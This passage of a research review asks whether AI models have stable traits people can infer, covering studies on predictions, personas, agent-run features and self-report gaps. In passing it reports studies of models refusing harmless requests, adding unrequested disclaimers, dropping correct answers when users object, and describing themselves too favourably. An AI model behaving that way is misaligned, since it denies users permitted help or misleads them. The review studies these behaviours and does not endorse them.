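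They also compared inferences about models with inferences about people. In this smaller study, participants knew that each answer came from either a human or a machine, but not which. Their predictions were more accurate for humans. When they were confident that a person would answer another question correctly, the person usually did, but their confidence was a poorer guide to whether a language model would. Participants couldn't tell the two apart, so they had to use the same reasoning for both. The result is what one would expect if people apply their usual habits of judgement to machines, but less accurately. However, only 15 people supplied the human answers, and the questions covered only high-school chemistry and simple logic puzzles.

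### Projecting human difficulty onto a machine

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people expect problems that are hard for humans to be hard for a language model too. They took 414 mathematics problems from an international school test and measured each one's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people, and its success on a problem was unrelated to how hard people found it.

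The researchers paid 222 participants to predict how a randomly chosen person would do on some of the problems, and 911 others to predict how ChatGPT would do. Neither group knew about the other. Roughly, they predicted these chances of success:

| | Easiest problems | Hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| A randomly chosen person | 85% | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 90% | 65% |

Participants expected ChatGPT to struggle with the problems that people find hard, though less than a person would. They might have thought that human difficulty matters less for a machine, or only that ChatGPT was very good at mathematics. To separate these explanations, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about how well people would do. Their predictions about people fell with difficulty about as steeply as predictions about ChatGPT did. This favours the second explanation, although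 predictions that are very high throughout also have less room to fall.

Participants then saw how the person or ChatGPT had done on another problem. Success on a very hard problem raised their confidence more than success on a very easy one, by about 16 percentage points for a person and 13 for ChatGPT. Failure on an easy problem lowered it more than failure on a hard one, though the difference was smaller for ChatGPT than for people. Participants' judgements of ChatGPT were close to their judgements of people, and unlike most experiments on computers and robots, this one measured both.

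The participants did not necessarily reason badly, since they had no way of knowing that ChatGPT's results were unrelated to how hard the problems were for humans, and human difficulty is a natural first guess. Dreyfuss and Raux therefore ran another experiment in which people could learn from experience. In each of 60 rounds, participants gave a problem to either a human or an AI system and saw whether the answer was right. Humans were better at the easy problems (78% against 66%) and the AI system was better at the hard ones (66% against 23%), so the best policy was to give easy problems to humans and hard ones to the AI system.

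At the end, many participants still chose the AI system for everything. When it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% did this and 55% chose the best policy, which was to divide the work. When the researchers described it as a "black box", only 15% chose it for everything and 73% chose the best policy. With fewer than 60 people in each group, these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that a human-like presentation makes it harder to notice that a machine's strengths are unlike a person's.

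Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar pattern with a real chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed about 900 parents and expectant parents some of its useless answers. If someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to install one is useless, but a person could have misunderstood the question that way. An answer about baby food is equally useless and much stranger. Of the people who saw the first kind of mistake, 49% then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger kind. Other parents had rated most of the chatbot's answers as very useful, so the strange mistakes made it seem worse than it was.

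ChatGPT 3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 are now old, and their mistakes don't show what current models can do. Today's leading models can easily do a sum like the one Llama 2 got wrong. The findings about people may last longer, because users will keep judging models by a few answers. But whether those judgements mislead them depends on how much the order of tasks from easiest to hardest differs between models and people, and researchers have to measure that again for each generation of models. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that people's expectations of models may also change as they learn.

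### One bad system or a bad kind of system?

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, found that people generalise more readily from one algorithm's failure to another algorithm than from one official's failure to another official. For example, a passenger who gets the wrong refund from a ticket clerk will probably not conclude that the clerk at the next window gets refunds wrong too, but she would probably be quicker to draw that conclusion about ticket machines. They ran 13 preregistered studies, with 3,724 participants, on how people respond to failures in government services, such as an automated system in Arkansas that wrongly cut disabled people's hours of care.

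Longoni and colleagues explain this with the familiar finding that people think members of other groups are more alike than members of their own. They asked 300 people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how far various humans and algorithms belonged to the same group as themselves. The average was 5.34 for the humans and 1.86 for the algorithms. In the main studies, people who learned of a failure also thought algorithms were more alike than humans are, which partly explained the effect.

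People unsurprisingly don't count algorithms as members of their own group, but that doesn't show that they see algorithms as a rival social group. They may think algorithms are alike because they know little about them, or because they know that software, unlike an official's brain, can be copied, so two agencies can use the same program. Longoni and colleagues reply that government systems come from many different suppliers and are unlikely to be similar. That reply is weaker for chatbots, because companies often build theirs on the same few language models. If the station's chatbot invents a refund rule and the passenger's bank uses the same model, she has some reason to be wary of the bank's chatbot too.

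These studies concerned the failures, not the manner, of decision systems that people read about. Kadambi's participants talked to nine versions of a chatbot and rated their warmth very differently. They apparently attributed warmth to the particular version, or at least to that conversation, rather than to chatbots in general. So people may attribute a chatbot's manner to the individual system but its mistakes to all systems of its kind.

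The researchers' questions may have produced this contrast, though. Kadambi and colleagues asked about "this AI", Chen and colleagues asked about language models in general, and Longoni and colleagues asked about a second algorithm. A fairer comparison would ask the same questions about both traits. Four groups of passengers could each deal with a curt chatbot, an inaccurate chatbot, a curt clerk or an inaccurate clerk. They would then all predict how the same chatbot or clerk, and one from another company, would treat the next passenger.

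As in the test with the robot Robin, the researchers would also have to vary what the second chatbot shared with the first, such as its name, underlying model or instructions. A passenger who thinks "this chatbot is rude" may never have considered which of these she means. She didn't have to make that distinction when she judged the clerk.

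## Do artificial agents have stable traits to be inferred?

The passenger can be right or wrong about her chatbot's rudeness only if the chatbot has stable traits. *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?* gives a reason to doubt that machines have such traits. In that experiment, participants watched the robot Pepper give a speech it had not chosen and concluded that it opposed medical marijuana. Edwards and Edwards decline to call this an error. They argue that most people take beliefs and attitudes to involve some inner experience, which present robots lack. Unlike a student told to defend Castro, who may privately dislike him, a robot has no private opinion that could differ from its speech.

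### An opinion or a habit?

The argument works for attitudes in this sense. Pepper has no opinion about marijuana for an observer to get wrong. If she thinks the robot feels strongly about it, her mistake is to believe that robots have such opinions.

Something can have a lasting tendency without inner experience. Glass feels nothing, but people who know it is brittle handle it carefully. If Pepper's operators load the opposite speech in the afternoon, a viewer who saw the morning's speech and expected Pepper to keep arguing against legalisation has made an ordinary mistake, because she took the effect of an assignment for a lasting tendency.

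Observers can more easily mistake instructed behaviour for a stable trait in a language model than in a robot with one fixed script. A model that argues against legalisation when a user tells it to may give the next user a balanced answer. Researchers can test this by running the same model without the instruction, whereas Jones and Harris could not check what their invented writers really thought. Whether an artificial agent has traits therefore depends on how consistent its behaviour is across occasions, which researchers can measure.

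### Looking for traits in recorded work

People increasingly use language models as agents that carry out tasks in many steps, such as searching the web, running commands and writing messages. Software called a harness passes the model's commands to other programs and returns the results. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 345,667 public records of agent runs. They removed unsuitable records and kept at most 30 for each combination of model, type of task and harness, which left 27,803 runs by 80 models, with 12 types of task and 50 harnesses.

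They calculated 318 features for each run. Of these, 211 described what the agent did, such as how often it made a plan just after checking its results. Another language model had sorted the text of every step into ten kinds of behaviour. The other 107 features described the agent's wording, such as the share of polite words.

A model that people mostly tested on customer service will look more polite than one they mostly tested on programming, even if the two would behave identically on the same task. Zhao and colleagues therefore treated each value as a sum:

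feature value = average + task + harness + model + remainder

They estimated the effects of task and harness and subtracted them, as Gilbert and Malone's observer subtracts the wind from the balloon's climb. If customer-service runs contained two percentage points more polite words whichever model wrote them, they subtracted two points from every customer-service run. This assumes that a harness changes all models equally. If one harness made only one model terse, some of that terseness would remain in the model's score.

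The adjusted features then had to pass three tests:

| Test | What the researchers compared | Minimum | Features left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable within a task | Two random halves of each model's runs on one type of task | Reliability of 0.7 | 179 |
| Consistent across tasks | The models' averages on different types of task | Average correlation of 0.3 | 118 |
| Different between models | Variance between models and total variance | 10% of the total | 79 |

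Politeness passed all three tests. A model's politeness in half of its programming runs predicted its politeness in the other half well, models that were polite in one type of task tended to be polite in others, and differences between models accounted for 13% of the variance.

Zhao and colleagues grouped the 79 surviving features by which ones rose and fell together across models, and found six factors, two of which concern actions. A "planful" model writes down its next action at almost every step, and a "deliberate" one analyses its latest observation before it acts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 were among the most planful, and GPT-5.1 was the least. The other four factors concern wording, and their names are easy to misread. "Talkative" models write full sentences instead of terse notes, however much they write, and "responsible" ones use words like "we", "you" and "please". "Energetic"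 models use cheerful interjections when describing their checks, and "absolutist" ones often write "not", "never" and "always".

### What the selection builds in

The researchers had discarded the inconsistent features, so the consistency of the rest is not a discovery. A psychologist who measured 318 human habits and dropped those that varied with the setting would also make people look consistent. It is more informative that only a quarter of the features survived, although some of the others may have failed because they were hard to measure.

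Zhao and colleagues set the threshold for the second test at 0.3 to match Mischel's figure for people. But they correlated averages over many runs, which contain less chance variation than single acts, so a model can pass the test and still be less consistent than a person.

To check that no single type of task had produced the factors, they repeated the whole analysis twelve times, leaving out a different type each time. The planful and deliberate factors were almost unchanged every time. The absolutist factor was the least stable, and in one repetition it did not appear.

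The accuracy of the labels is a bigger worry. One person labelled 56 steps by hand, and agreement with the labelling model was only 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was even lower for planning (0.22) and reasoning (0.14), on which the planful and deliberate factors depend. A labelling model that made the same mistakes every time would still produce features that pass all three tests. The models probably differ in some lasting way, but it is less certain that they differ in planning. A model that plans without writing its plans down would also look unplanful.

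### How much can one run reveal?

The third test requires only 10% of the variance to lie between models. For a feature at that minimum, a single run has a reliability of 0.10, so two runs by the same model would hardly resemble each other more than runs by different models. By the averaging formula that Epstein's argument relies on, the average of 30 runs has a reliability of:

(30 × 0.10) ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.10) ≈ 0.77

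The same calculation for three of the surviving features gives:

| Feature | Reliability of one run | Reliability of 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Use of "we" | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Share of behaviour that is planning | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| Polite words | 0.13 | 0.82 |

A model can therefore have a real tendency to be polite that a user would struggle to detect in one run. The passenger has even less evidence, because each of these runs had at least five steps and she received three words. If the figure for politeness applied to her exchange and she got a reply two standard deviations ruder than average, she should expect the underlying model to be only about a quarter of a standard deviation ruder than other models.

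The share of variance between models is in a similar range to the share between people, but the figure for models is inflated because Zhao and colleagues had already dropped every feature below 10%.

### Can a model describe its own behaviour?

If the passenger asked the chatbot whether it is usually curt, its answer might be a poor substitute for observing it over thirty conversations. Zhao and colleagues compared their six factors with the models' answers to a Big Five questionnaire. Ignoring sign, the correlations averaged 0.11, compared with about 0.30 between people's self-descriptions and matching behaviour. Even 0.11 may overstate the connection. The reported p-values imply that the comparison included about 65 models, and with that many, unrelated scores would give an average correlation of about 0.10.

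The Big Five describe how people differ, but models may differ in other ways. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) therefore wrote 300 questions about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each model answered every question 30 times, and its answers were very consistent. Contreras then collected the models' replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate some of them. These ratings agreed fairly well with those of a panel of language models (0.51), but the models' self-descriptions correlated only 0.09 with the people's ratings. The correlation was −0.14 for caution, which people rated most reliably. It was 0.40 for wordiness, but that could still be chance with only 25 models.

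Models do no better when researchers ask them to predict their behaviour instead of describing their personality. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models questions such as how often they would abandon a correct answer in a given school subject if the user objected. Across nine sets of tests, the predictions correlated 0.04 with the models' actual behaviour. Showing the models the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well (0.28). Their self-predictions therefore seem to be mostly what they would predict for any AI agent, although they described themselves more favourably than AI agents in general.

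The best predictor was the average behaviour of other models (0.53), so the people in Longoni's studies who generalised from one algorithm's failure to another were partly right. How well such generalisations work depends on the behaviour. Models largely find the same school subjects hard, but differ much more in the situations in which they violate a policy.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared 12 models' self-descriptions with their behaviour in tasks from psychology, such as a card game that measures risk-taking. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction expected from research on people, about what chance would give. The largest Qwen model did better, with 82% of its links in the expected direction. These were older models, and none was designed to reason at length before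 answering.

### Is the gap wider than in people?

People's descriptions of themselves are also a limited guide to what they do. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* describes a study that searched 200 everyday behaviours for the ten most closely related to each Big Five trait. Even for these ten, the average correlation with the trait ranged from only 0.18 for emotional stability to 0.36 for extraversion. Participants reported their own behaviour, which probably made the correlations higher than an observer would have found.

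In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) had 47 people and ten models fill in the same questionnaire about their values, then choose what to do in dilemmas adapted from online requests for advice. The correlation between stated values and choices was 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models, so the models' choices matched their stated values only slightly less well than people's did.

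But this correlation shows whether an agent that ranks kindness above power also chooses the kind option more often, not whether an agent that claims to be kinder than others is kinder than they are. The ten models could hardly have passed that second test, because their choices were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.99 between any two models. Between people, the correlations ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Part of this difference arises because each person faced about 107 dilemmas and most models faced thousands, so chance affected the people's averages more. Still, if models choose so similarly, their values do little to distinguish one model from another.

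The answer also depends on how researchers measure the gap between self-described and observed traits. Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ActTraitBench*, averaged the squared difference between the two scores. The result was 0.445 for people and 1.541 for a large Qwen3 model, although Han's group had found unusually good agreement in a model of the same family and size. A small Qwen3 model scored 0.189, but its answers and its behaviour both stayed near the middle of every scale. Yang and colleagues had also kept only tasks that worked for people, which biases the comparison in people's favour.

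### Personas and stories

Companies and users often give a model a persona, a description of the character it should adopt. If a persona gave the model a trait, the persona's effects should carry over to new tasks. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, tested this with three games about a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a stolen diamond. The games differed only in their stories. In each, the agent could read documents, talk to characters, run tests or move around, with the same stages and limits. Three models played a total of 1,890 sessions with ten personas, such as someone who "prefers learning through conversation".

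The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variance in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. Agents talked most when investigating the disease, read most when fixing the computer and ran the most tests when solving the theft. In two of the three models, agents that talked more about the disease were less successful, so they were not just adapting sensibly to each story.

A strong effect of the story does not rule out traits. Everyone may talk more at a party than in a library, and the same person may still be the most talkative in both. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted each story's average and checked whether a persona still stood out in the same ways across stories. The persona that liked conversation was somewhat consistent, with an average correlation of 0.44 between stories, compared with −0.13 for a "big picture" thinker.

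The difference lay in the wording, since "conversation" names something the agent could do in every game, unlike "high-level patterns". Replacing the concrete words in one of the more consistent personas with abstract ones reduced its consistency by 95%. A persona that works only when it names an action is more like an instruction to talk to people than a trait like sociability.

This may explain why personas often change what models say about themselves more than what they do. When Han and colleagues gave models an agreeable persona, the models rated themselves much more agreeable but were hardly more likely to give in to a user's opinion. Yang and colleagues also found that most models expressed their personas more consistently in self-descriptions than in decisions.

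*Stable Personas* (2026) gives a more favourable picture. It reports that the format of the prompt explained less than 1% of the variance in how strongly models expressed an assigned persona, whether the models or observers rated it. Without a persona, the models' behaviour was less stable. But the experiment compared one conversation with another, so a persona that was stable in it might still not carry over from a scenario about a disease outbreak to one about a computer fault.

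In the study by Huang and colleagues, rewording changed the models' questionnaire scores by about 9.3% on average, but their choices in dilemmas by only 2.5%. Other changes in context have larger effects. According to *PTCBENCH* (2026), models' measured personalities shift with places and events in much the same ways as people's do, but substantially more. For example, they become more neurotic under stress. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) cites evidence that the same model cooperates more in a game when the instructions are in English than in Arabic or Mandarin.

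### Whose trait is it?

If the company's instructions make the chatbot curt, the passenger may be right to call it a curt chatbot and wrong to call it a curt model. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) uses a notation that helps to separate the two:

π<sub>θ</sub>(y | x, c)

Let *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*, *c*) be the probability that a model gives reply *y* when a user asks *x* and the operator's standing instructions are *c*, where θ stands for the numbers the model learned in training. A trait of the model is a tendency that remains when both the questions and the instructions change. A trait of the product need only remain when the questions change, because the company keeps the model and the instructions the same.

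The passenger can ignore this difference when she is only predicting what this chatbot will do tomorrow. But if she expects the same manner from her bank's chatbot because it uses the same model, she has to treat the rail company's instructions as part of the situation. She can then wrongly attribute to the model what the instructions produced, a mistake that Edwards and Edwards thought impossible for robots.

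A persona is distinct from both the instructions and the model, because several sets of instructions may bring out the same character, perhaps from more than one model. *LLM Persona Unlearning* describes a theory by Marks and colleagues (2026) in which a model first learns to produce many characters from the text it reads, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If the theory is right, a model stripped of the company's instructions would still have a persona, the Assistant, whose manner comes from the developer's training.

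Developers can also change that manner while keeping the product's name. Zhao and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.18 standard deviations more energetic than the average model, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 0.79 standard deviations less energetic. Someone who had correctly learned from many conversations to expect cheerful commentary from Sonnet 4.5 would have been wrong to expect it from Sonnet 4.6.
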